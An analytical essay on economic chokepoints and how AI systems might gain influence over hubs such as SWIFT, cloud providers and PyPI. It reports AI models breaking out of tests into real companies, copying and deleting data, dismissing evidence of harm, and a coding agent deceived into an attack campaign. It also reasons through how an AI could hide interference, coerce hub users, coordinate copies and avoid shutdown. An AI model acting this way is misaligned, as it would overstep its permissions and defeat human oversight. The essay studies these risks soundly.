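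The Strait of Hormuz counts as a hub because ships from Kuwait, Qatar and most other Gulf ports cannot avoid it, and pipelines across Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can carry only part of the oil. Iran could also influence private firms, much as the US Treasury influences banks. A shipping company weighs a small chance of losing a tanker against the profit from one voyage, just as a bank weighs a small chance of a huge fine against a client's fees.

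Unlike American control of dollar clearing, Iran's control of the strait rests on force, which others can contest. UALR Public Radio's *Modern economic chokepoints in war and the impact on geopolitics* (2026) reported that by May both Iran and the United States were blockading the strait. Either country could stop ships but could not guarantee safe passage without the other. The holder of a financial hub can usually both block access and guarantee it, so it can reward those who comply. The strait also gives Iran little of the panopticon effect, because anyone can follow most tankers by satellite.

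Iran did try to sell access. In early April it was demanding about $1 for each barrel that passed, according to ZNetwork's *Empires of Flow Control*, which argues that managing traffic works better than stopping it. A tanker with two million barrels would pay $2 million on a cargo worth around $200 million at the time, which fits easily within the participation constraint. At normal traffic, the toll would raise about $7 billion a year. Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* (2026) warns that access to such waterways may come to depend on political relationships rather than the established norm of open transit.

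Sources disagree about how much the closure hurt Iran. Fishman writes that tankers with Iranian oil sailed freely while others held back. The Blavatnik School sees Iran as trapped by its own closure, because its oil revenue also depended on the strait. The American blockade made the Blavatnik School's description more accurate as the crisis went on.

The closure did enormous harm and changed some policies. Washington shifted its war aims, eased sanctions on Russian oil and lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to bring prices down. But Iran did not get everything it wanted. In late April it offered to reopen the strait if questions about its nuclear programme were postponed, and President Trump rejected the offer, according to The New Republic's *Transcript* of a podcast. The strait was still closed in July, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint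 Disruptions* (2026) appeared. By August the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, were also attacking Saudi shipping, according to *Beyond Hormuz* (Cronin, Harris and colleagues, 2026).

Leverage from control of the Strait of Hormuz may fade faster than leverage from the dollar. In *The Harm from Hormuz*, Krugman expects serious damage in the short run but thinks the world could shift substantially to other energy sources within a year or two. Because no network effect ties them to the strait, importers can buy electric cars and solar panels, and Gulf producers can build pipelines, without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

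## How could an AI system come to influence a hub?

A state can control a hub from outside because the people who run it have to obey the law. When the US Treasury told American banks to close Sberbank's accounts, it did not need access to their computers. An AI system has no jurisdiction, so a bank can legally ignore its instructions.

An AI system can therefore affect a hub only through the machines and people that run it. The hub's owners might give it part of the work, the people in charge might act on its advice, or it might enter the hub's computers without permission. Any of these could give it influence, which is less than control. For example, it has some influence over a payment hub if a single payment goes through or fails because of what it did, but that alone does not make it the hub holder.

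### Work that people hand over

SWIFT has offered banks AI-based fraud detection since January 2025. According to Swift (2024), the service uses pseudonymised data from the billions of transactions that cross the network each year to flag suspicious payments, so that banks can act in real time. By September 2025 Swift counted more than 50 uses of AI, including trials and pilots. The fraud warnings concern single payments. Disconnecting a whole bank is a separate decision, which people made in the cases of Iran, North Korea and Russia.

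Software has a larger role in sanctions screening, because correspondent banks handle too many payments for people to check every name against the sanctions lists. As Allen and Hatfield (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, banks often use programs that look for approximate matches, for example by counting the letter changes needed to turn one name into another. When two names are close enough, the program raises an alert for a person to review. Many of these alerts are false alarms because the program compares only letters. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co."

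Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models do better, using 2,756 pairs of names and addresses based on the US lists. On average, the larger models raised 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only for uncertain cases. The near-matches in the test were artificial, and a bank's live payments might be harder or easier to judge.

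The software company SymphonyAI has gone further and let AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps) close alerts themselves. According to FinTech Global's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* (2026), the agents agreed with human investigators in more than 98 percent of cases during a client's trial, and they sent doubtful cases to people along with written reasons. Fifty agents together handled more than 300 alerts an hour, so one person checking all their decisions would have had less than 12 seconds for each.

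The alerts an agent closes matter more than those it passes on, because nobody may look at them again. Suppose a bank's agents close 9,000 alerts a day, including nine that are real matches. If the bank rechecks a random 1 percent, or 90 alerts, it will find one mistake about every 11 days. Random mistakes would do little to weaken sanctions. But if all nine favoured the same company, that company would be partly exempt from sanctions, and the bank might take months to notice. There is no known case of this kind.

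Banks say they keep people in charge of important decisions. PYMNTS's *Inside HSBC's Push to Marry AI With Accountability* reports that HSBC uses AI in real-time fraud and sanctions screening but retains human oversight. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 percent of the firms it surveyed used AI. The Stack reports that 55 percent of the AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous, and most were in functions with little impact. The autonomous share is probably higher now, two years later, because agents are much more capable.

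Cloud providers have also let AI tools change running systems. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was using the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, when its Cost Explorer service went down. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the tool had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineer, who did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role and argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. It now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. According to The Stack, the company said the outage affected only that service and prompted no customer inquiries.

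In either version of events, Kiro could do whatever the engineer's permissions allowed. People decide how much an AI system in this position can do, and they can decide badly without noticing.

AI developers are becoming hubs, and they use AI to monitor their models. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs that the models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, which the company's own model, Claude, then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work to do the same review. Anthropic's staff therefore depended on Claude to identify which transcripts needed their attention.

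### Advice that people follow

An AI system can influence a hub without access to its machines by advising people who have the authority to change them. After several outages of its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools. In that incident, the company said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026).

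An AI system could influence whom a government sanctions by ranking the cases that officials review. Suppose officials are considering 500 companies and ask an AI system to summarize the files and rank them. They read the top 50 files and sign 20 orders. Although officials approve every order, the ranking determines which 450 files they don't read.

It is hard to know how often officials or executives rely on AI in this way, because a decision based on an AI system's advice looks like any other. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) describe intense interest in using language models to analyse documents for policy work, but that interest does not show that officials let the models make policy decisions.

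*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems could gain influence in this way without seizing power. On this account, economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Citizens can vote, customers can take their money elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do people's work better or more cheaply, organizations that insist on human judgment will fall behind those that do not. Politicians might still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Checking the answers might then require more AI.

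The closest historical parallel Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if a state's revenue comes mainly from AI companies' profits and AI systems do most of the government's work.

Hubs have depended on people in the same way. SWIFT's managers refused to hand over its records in 1992, and some US Treasury officials resisted the first financial sanctions. If AI systems did these jobs, whether they resisted would depend on how their developers had trained them. These dangers do not require a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call them systemic risks because they arise from the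 way many organizations adopt AI rather than from one system behaving badly.

The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held so far, but progress in AI does not determine how much authority institutions will give AI systems. Competition is also weaker at a hub than in most businesses. A bank that reviews sanctions alerts by hand may lose money to a faster rival, but SWIFT's users are locked in, so it can keep human approval even if that is slower. Competitive pressure is therefore likely to be strongest on the banks and companies around a hub, and on governments that fear falling behind other governments.

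If every official took advice from the same model, a single bias in it could push thousands of decisions in the same direction. Officials who consulted competing models would sometimes get conflicting advice and have to judge for themselves.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Intrusion is the route closest to a seizure of power, but it can fall far short of controlling a hub. In February 2016, for example, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that a hacking team backed by the North Korean government was responsible.

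Das and Spicer's investigation for Reuters found that the thieves requested $951 million in 35 payments. The New York Fed rejected the first set of orders because they did not name the banks that should pass the money on. The thieves corrected the orders and sent them again, and five payments worth $101 million went through automatically.

The orders were odd for Bangladesh Bank, which had sent fewer than two per working day over the previous eight months, none of them to pay an individual. Most of the new orders were payments to individuals. But the New York Fed had no system for spotting fraud in real time and usually looked for unusual payments a day later.

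A coincidence helped to save the other $850 million. Much of the money was to go to a bank in the Philippines whose address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match led staff to examine the orders more closely. Four payments containing the same word had already gone through, with $81 million going to the Philippines. Most of that money disappeared into casinos, and only about $15 million had been recovered by 2025. The fifth payment, $20 million to Sri Lanka, came back because of a spelling mistake in the order.

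The thieves never controlled either hub. Reuters' *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016) quotes the New York Fed's statement that SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders, and SWIFT's statement that it saw no sign of a breach in its network. The thieves could give only the orders that Bangladesh Bank could give. They could not read other banks' messages, disconnect a bank or spend another country's reserves. They asked for about 0.1 percent of what the New York Fed handled in a day.

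To control SWIFT, an intruder would have to get into its own systems and stay there while its staff tried to remove them. Sending fraudulent payments through the network is a simpler crime, but AI may make it harder, since SWIFT's AI-based fraud detection service is meant to flag unusual payments before the money leaves.

### AI models that broke into real companies

AI systems can now do much of the work of an intrusion. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations. The group deceived the agent into treating the campaign as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few points. The campaign succeeded against a few targets, but the agent also invented some results, so the operators had to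 check its claims.

In 2026, AI models entered real companies' systems without anyone intending it. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had left a test environment it believed was isolated. They found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Meta reported in August that its AI had also hacked another company. Of the incidents disclosed that summer, the one at Hugging Face came closest to entering a hub, because many developers get open-weight models there. But reaching a platform's systems is different from deciding who may use it or what they may download.

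OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, where it found four incidents. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had also run them without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

| Model | What it did outside the test | What it did when there were signs that the systems were real |
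|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Stated that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software | Kept stating that it was in a simulation and continued |
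| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After learning more, Anthropic concluded in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm.

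The evidence against Mythos 5 was the strongest. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

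Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between models and no attempts to conceal their actions. This suggests that the models were trying too hard to complete a task rather than to gain power. But the evidence about their motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches a decision. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The evaluation organization METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

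Woodward and Rogoyski reject the description of OpenAI's models as "rogue" because it shifts responsibility away from the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. A similar criticism applies to Anthropic's tests, whose instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Better isolation would have prevented all four incidents but would not have corrected the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorized actions.

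When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

The PyPI incident resembles the Bangladesh theft. Mythos 5 used PyPI, a hub for software, as an ordinary member would, by opening an account and uploading a package. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed and run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model gained no control over what else PyPI distributed, but an ordinary account was enough to reach organizations it had no prior information about.

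People were slow to notice these incidents. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic did not identify the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. A new AI monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it took the model's reasoning as evidence that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

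No AI system is known to have taken control of a hub against its owners' wishes. The 2026 incidents show that AI models can enter real companies' systems when nobody intended them to, and that the models' developers may not find out for months. It is still conjecture that a model would seek out a hub for its own purposes and keep control of it when people tried to remove the model.

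## What would control of a hub give an AI system?

No AI system has held a hub, so what one could do with it has to be inferred from what states and hackers have done. Farrell and Newman describe two effects of controlling a hub, surveillance and coercion. An AI system could watch the hub's users about as well as a government can, but it would have much more trouble coercing them, because a target has to know about a threat before it can give in.

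### Watching

An actor that uses a hub only to monitor people doesn't need their cooperation. The US Treasury collected SWIFT's messages for years before most European governments knew about it. An AI system could do the same until someone noticed its access.

An AI system might also get more out of a hub's data. The Treasury's analysts searched only a small fraction of the messages they had, but an AI system could plausibly read them all. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about as many transcripts as SWIFT carried messages in 13 days of 2020.

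Some of this information would be worth money. Payments to lawyers and investment banks might reveal that one company was about to buy another, allowing the AI system to buy shares before the price rose. The messages might also show that the hub's owners had hired investigators. But the system would find it hard to hide its activity at a hub. Acting on such knowledge leaves evidence, and a long run of unusually profitable trades would interest a regulator. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists financial institutions and compute clusters among the places where a power-seeking AI system would probably encounter monitoring.

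### Why a threat exposes whoever makes it

To coerce someone, a hub holder has to make a threat that the target knows about and believes, and the target must expect to escape the harm if it complies. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that the political scientist Reid Pauly illustrates the last condition with a line from Thomas Schelling. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if it also means that someone who stops will not get shot.

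Strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, according to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025). Coercion often fails because targets expect punishment whatever they do. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, calls this the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of such promises to a state's power and its reputation for restraint. The United States damaged that reputation with Iran in 2018.

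An AI system that had secretly taken over a hub would have no such reputation. A bank that gave in could not know whether the system would make a second demand, or whether it would still control the hub a week later. Carlsmith notes that in a conflict AI systems may lack the "return address" that retaliation requires. Lacking one would protect the system, but it would also leave the bank with nobody to hold to the bargain.

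Ransomware gangs show that anonymous coercion can still work. They lock a victim's files, demand payment and often unlock the files afterwards, because future victims would have little reason to pay otherwise. But a gang can lock the files in one intrusion and then wait, whereas an AI system that threatened to block payments would have to keep control of the hub while its target decided whether to comply.

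An AI system with secret control of a hub would find it harder to keep that control once it made a threat. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes an attacker who threatens to open a particular dam's flood gates through its computers. The dam's operators can fix the weakness or disconnect the gates, which removes the attacker's leverage. Writers for the Belfer Center expect the same problem with secret assets in general. A bank that received a threat from inside a payment network could tell the network's owners, who would start searching for the source.

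Telling only the victim reduces this risk. War on the Rocks points out that hackers can make themselves known to a victim privately, and that rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets to avoid escalation. A bank might also stay silent for fear that its depositors would panic. But the AI system would depend on the silence of everyone it threatened. If it threatened ten banks, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten did would be 35 percent.

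States can avoid this problem when their control rests on law. The United States announces its sanctions publicly, and doing so does not weaken its control over the banks in New York.

States and AI systems also face different risks in carrying out a threat. When a state cuts off a target, its own firms lose customers. An AI system has no exporters to protect, but blocking a large bank's payments would reveal the system's presence and might make it lose control of the hub. A target that understood this might doubt the threat and refuse to comply. If the system expected to lose the hub soon anyway, it would risk little by carrying out the threat and would have little reason to keep a promise.

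### Quiet favours

An AI system could also use a hub without threatening anyone, by treating some users slightly better than others. It could dismiss one company's sanctions alerts, or let another company's jobs wait longer in a cloud provider's queue. Nobody would have to obey it, and the users might never know they were being treated differently.

Small interference is hard to prove. Suppose a hub handles 10,000 payments a day for a company and about 100 of them normally fail. Chance alone makes that number vary by about 10 from day to day. If an AI system made 10 more payments fail each day, no single day would look strange. After 16 days the excess would reach 160, four times the variation that chance would typically produce over that period, which would be strong evidence that something was wrong. If the system made only 5 more fail each day, the company would need 64 days to get equally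 strong evidence. By then it would have lost 320 payments, so the smaller interference would do more damage in total because it lasted longer. This assumes that the company keeps good records and checks them, which many companies would not do.

An AI system can't extract a concession by favouring someone in secret, because people who don't know about a favour have no reason to return it. To get something back, it would have to reveal itself to the people it helped. But those people would have a motive to stay quiet that the victims of a threat lack. For example, a sanctioned company whose payments had started to go through would be unlikely to report it.

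Favours have another advantage over threats. Targets protect themselves against a cutoff they expect, but Clayton and colleagues find that promising a benefit changes firms' behaviour less, because it leaves their outside option unchanged. Users of a hub who got good service from an AI system would have little reason to build an alternative.

### What an AI system might use a hub for

Here, saying that an AI system "wants" something means only that the thing would help the system reach its objective, whatever that is. Carlsmith lists resources that would help with many different objectives, including money, computing power and human labour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an uncontrolled AI system might copy the methods of rogue states, such as theft, spying and blackmail. Neither work starts from the theory of network hubs, so the links between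 aims and hubs in this table are inferred.

| Aim | How a hub could help | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Trading on payment data, or diverting payments | Suspicious profits, or missing money |
| Computing power | Running on a cloud provider's idle chips | Unexplained use of chips and electricity |
| Information | Reading the traffic | Signs of access, or acting on what it learned |
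| Protection from shutdown | Users depend on the service it runs | Nothing, if the owners gave it the job |
| Human allies | Favours or payments to users | An ally who talks |

Controlling a payment hub would help an AI system steal money less than one might expect. SWIFT holds no money, and banks can freeze or return a payment once they learn it is fraudulent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, which requires no control of a hub.

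A cloud provider would be more useful. If an AI system as large as Kimi K3 could use 1 percent of the chips at a provider with 100,000 H200s without anyone noticing, it could run up to 100 extra copies of itself, at ten chips each. Buying those 1,000 chips would cost about $27 million, and the system would have to identify itself to a seller.

Protection from shutdown is the benefit that writers on AI risk most often connect with essential services. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier paper in which Hendrycks predicts that savvy agents will "enmesh themselves" in power grids and financial systems, which would make the agents harder to deactivate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen without the system planning it. People would gradually lose the skills to do the work themselves, until switching off the AI would stop services they need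 to survive.

This kind of protection requires no threats or secrecy, so it avoids most of the problems with coercion. But it is limited because people may depend on a hub without depending on the particular AI system that runs it. Banks could not do without SWIFT for a month, but if a competing program could take over its fraud detection within days, the current program has little protection. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating authority does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system.

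Human allies could do things an AI system can't do itself, such as sign a contract or argue against its removal. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to get people's help. Control of a hub would add another, since the hub's users already have something to gain from good treatment.

### Two weeks or two years

The damage a hub holder can threaten depends on how long it can keep the target out. Suppose exclusion from a payment hub costs a country 3 percent of its output for as long as it lasts. If the holder controls the hub for two weeks, the country can lose $3\% \times 2/52$, or about 0.12 percent of a year's output. If the holder controls it for two years, the country can lose 6 percent of a year's output. For a country that produces $1 trillion a year, those losses are about $1.2 billion and $60 billion.

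The target also has to consider how likely exclusion is. Let $L$ be the yearly loss from exclusion, $T$ the number of years the target expects it to last, and $C$ the cost of the demand. Let $p$ be the chance of exclusion if the target refuses, and $r$ the chance of exclusion even if it complies. Refusing then costs the target $pLT$ on average, and complying costs it $C + rLT$. It should comply only if

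$$C \le (p-r)\,L\,T.$$

This is the participation constraint with time and mistrust added. The table shows the largest demand a target would accept, as a share of one year's output, when $L$ is 3 percent.

| Length of exclusion | Certain threat, full trust ($p=1$, $r=0$) | Even chance, full trust ($p=0.5$, $r=0$) | Even chance, little trust ($p=0.5$, $r=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
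| Six months | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.3% |
| Two years | 6% | 3% | 1.2% |

A threat weakens as much when the target doubts that conceding will spare it as when it doubts that the hub holder will carry out the threat, because only the difference between $p$ and $r$ matters. If the target expects the same treatment whatever it does, it should concede nothing, however great the harm.

How long a hold on a hub lasts matters most for an AI system, because making a threat could shorten the hold. Suppose a hub's owners have a 5 percent chance each week of finding and ending a secret hold. The hold would last 20 weeks on average, and the target would lose about 1.2 percent of a year's output. A threat would alert the owners. If their weekly chance of ending the hold then rose to 50 percent, it would last two weeks on average and the loss would fall to 0.12 percent, so making the threat would remove nine-tenths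 of its force. By comparison, Iran's banks were cut off from SWIFT for about four years starting in 2012, and they had no way to remove the people who had disconnected them.

The calculation assumes that losses build up evenly, but losses from sudden disruptions often don't. Elliott and Jackson's upper bound for short-run losses was ten times the long-run figure. If that ratio applied to payments, a two-week exclusion would cost 1.2 percent of a year's output, the same as 20 weeks of exclusion at the steady rate. Companies that could not pay wages or suppliers for two weeks might fail, and their output would not return when payments resumed.

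A short threat can also be very powerful if it comes at the right time. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States wanted Britain to withdraw its troops from the canal. Investors were already selling the pound, and Washington threatened to sell pounds itself and to block emergency loans, including from the International Monetary Fund. Britain withdrew. Clayton and colleagues explain that threats to withhold this kind of support are especially powerful because countries need it when they are already in trouble. By the same logic, an AI system that could block payments for only a few days would have far more leverage during a bank run than in an ordinary week.

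Other errors have the opposite effect. After a short interruption, factories can recover some of their lost output by working overtime. Over two years, a target would find other ways to pay, so its loss would probably be less than 6 percent. Harm that has already happened gives no leverage, because the target cannot undo it by complying, so an AI system that suddenly disrupted a hub might do enormous damage without gaining anything.

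### Copies at several hubs

States must agree to combine their threats, as the United States and the European Union did over Iran in 2012, and one government agency may resist another. Clayton and colleagues note that allies often have no direct interest in a joint threat and take part only because they are threatened themselves.

Copies of one AI system might not need to bargain in this way. Carlsmith suggests that they may be able to coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people can. If copies worked at several hubs, they could in principle cut a target off from all those hubs in the same minute.

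A combined threat could be much stronger than separate ones, just as two suppliers of the same input can do more damage together. A company that had spread its cloud services across three providers to protect itself would have no backup if it lost all three at once.

At some hubs, an AI system would need many copies to match what a state can do with one order. The US Treasury could shut Sberbank out of dollar payments because every American bank had to obey. A copy inside one correspondent bank could block payments only at that bank, and the customer could switch to another.

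More copies also mean more chances of discovery. If a copy at one hub had a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed each month, it would have a 53 percent chance of going unnoticed for six months. With copies at five hubs, each running the same independent risk, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed for six months would be about 4 percent. The owners of one hub would probably warn the others, so a single discovery could end the whole arrangement.

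Copies of a model might also disagree. They share the same weights, but each acts on what it has seen, which is why copies of Mythos 5 judged the same computer output differently in Anthropic's study of the PyPI incident. Two copies at different hubs could likewise disagree about whether to make a threat. They would also have to communicate, and the hubs' owners might be watching the channels they used. Anthropic's four incidents provide little evidence about whether copies would coordinate, since those models had no evident reason to do so.

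### Who would hold the power?

Carlsmith argues that an AI system might seek such power for itself. The argument concerns systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks such as hacking or strategy. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system whose objectives conflicted with people's would have a reason to gain power and keep it. People would still have strong incentives to deploy such systems, because they would be very useful and would appear to behave well in tests. Carlsmith also expects automated infrastructure to be easier for an AI system to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. If so, each job automated at a hub would make the hub easier for an AI system to take over.

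In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent. These are rough personal estimates for the whole argument, and the capture of a hub is only one of many ways such a catastrophe could happen. Carlsmith also stresses that seeking power is a long way from getting it, because people would be watching and would have AI systems of their own. The incidents of 2026 support the argument about ability, since models broke into real companies. They offer little support for the argument about motives, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises. That finding would not reassure Carlsmith much, because a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment if an early attempt to take power would probably fail.

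Hendrycks and colleagues expect future power to come from AI chips. A large group of AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, so whoever has the chips to run them can turn money directly into labour. On this view, an AI system would gain more from controlling a cloud provider than from controlling SWIFT, because chips would let it act, while SWIFT's messages would only give it information. But chips sit in large buildings with known addresses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. An AI system that depended on a few data centres would be exposed to the same attacks, unless it had spread copies of itself widely, as they fear it might.

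A person could also direct the AI system. *AI-enabled coups*, published on the forum LessWrong, warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. A minister who wanted to cut off a political opponent's bank from a hub would normally need other people to do it, and they could object. AI systems that obeyed the minister could do the work without them.

Working with the minister would solve most of the problems that an AI system would have alone. The minister has legal authority and so can make the threat publicly, can negotiate, and may still be in office in two years. The AI system would add speed and serve as a staff that does not resign. A LessWrong commenter raises a further danger. Someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep them in check at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, they could then keep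 the power for themselves.

Farrell himself doubts that large AI models are the kind of thing that could hold power. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them with writing, markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarizes what millions of people have written, much as a market price summarizes what millions of buyers and sellers know. People often talk about markets as if they had intentions, and on this view they make the same mistake about chatbots. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeat the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

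Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial systems might one day act as agents, but in 2025 they thought such systems were very far from human abilities. That judgment now looks outdated, because what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in 2026 is hard to describe as summarizing text.

Their argument about ownership has held up better. They worry that a few companies own the most capable models and could take most of the benefits at other people's expense. If many banks and cloud providers ran on the same company's model, that company might learn things about their business that no single hub could reveal, and the government with jurisdiction over the company could demand that information. This would be the familiar kind of weaponized interdependence, with an AI developer in the position SWIFT held in 2001. The events of June 2026 fit this account. Lutnick and Anthropic decided whether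 foreigners could use Fable 5, and the model had no part in the decision.

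## Could people cut off an AI system that held a hub?

An AI system that held a hub would depend on other hubs to keep running. It would need chips, a data centre to house them, electricity and accounts on other people's computers, and all of these belong to someone who has to obey a government's laws. So although the system could use the hub as leverage by cutting people off from it, they would also have leverage over the system because they could cut off what it needs to run.

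To take the hub back, people would have to end the system's access to it and keep the system from regaining access, but they would not have to destroy every copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly treats an out-of-control AI system as contained when it can no longer operate freely, even if it survives.

### What an AI system needs to keep running

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that people already know which accounts and machines the system is using.

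| What the system needs | Who could withdraw it | How quickly | How the system might keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its login at the hub | The hub's owners | Minutes | Other logins it has stolen or created |
| Access to a model on its developer's servers | The developer | Hours | Another developer's model, or downloaded weights |
| Rented servers | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Servers at another provider |
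| Electricity | The data centre's operator, or the utility | Seconds for the operator; a day or more for the utility if there are backup generators | Copies in other buildings |
| New chips | Governments with power over chip production | Months or years | Chips already installed |

Switching off a server is quick, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the program can start again elsewhere. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it does not undo what the system has already done outside the building, such as sending a payment.

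Cutting off the most concentrated inputs to AI would take the longest to have an effect. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market, so a market with one firm scores 10,000. The market for machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000, and advanced packaging scores 8,100. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, about the same as a market with seven equal firms. Stopping ASML's deliveries of chip-printing machines would reduce the supply of chips in later years but would not affect a system that was already running. To stop that system, people would have to reach whichever of several cloud providers was running it.

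They might also need help from another government. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. That concentration helps if the government where the system runs wants it stopped. But if the system held a hub in Belgium and ran on servers in China, Belgian officials could order the hub's owners to lock it out but could only ask Beijing to switch it off. Beijing would first want to know whether the system was acting alone. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

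Few laws deal with this kind of emergency. *The Law of Stop* finds that no legal instrument in force covers an AI system's servers, computing hardware or power supply. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the derivatives they controlled. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures, including ending access to a model and shutting a system down, but neither proposal sets the order of these steps. Owners can switch off their own equipment without a special law, so the gap in the law matters most when an owner hesitates or refuses.

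### Less than five hours

In June 2026, Anthropic at first refused to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon gave US officials its findings about the model on a Thursday evening. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. The 90-minute ultimatum came at 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, and expired with both models still running. The order restricting foreign access arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

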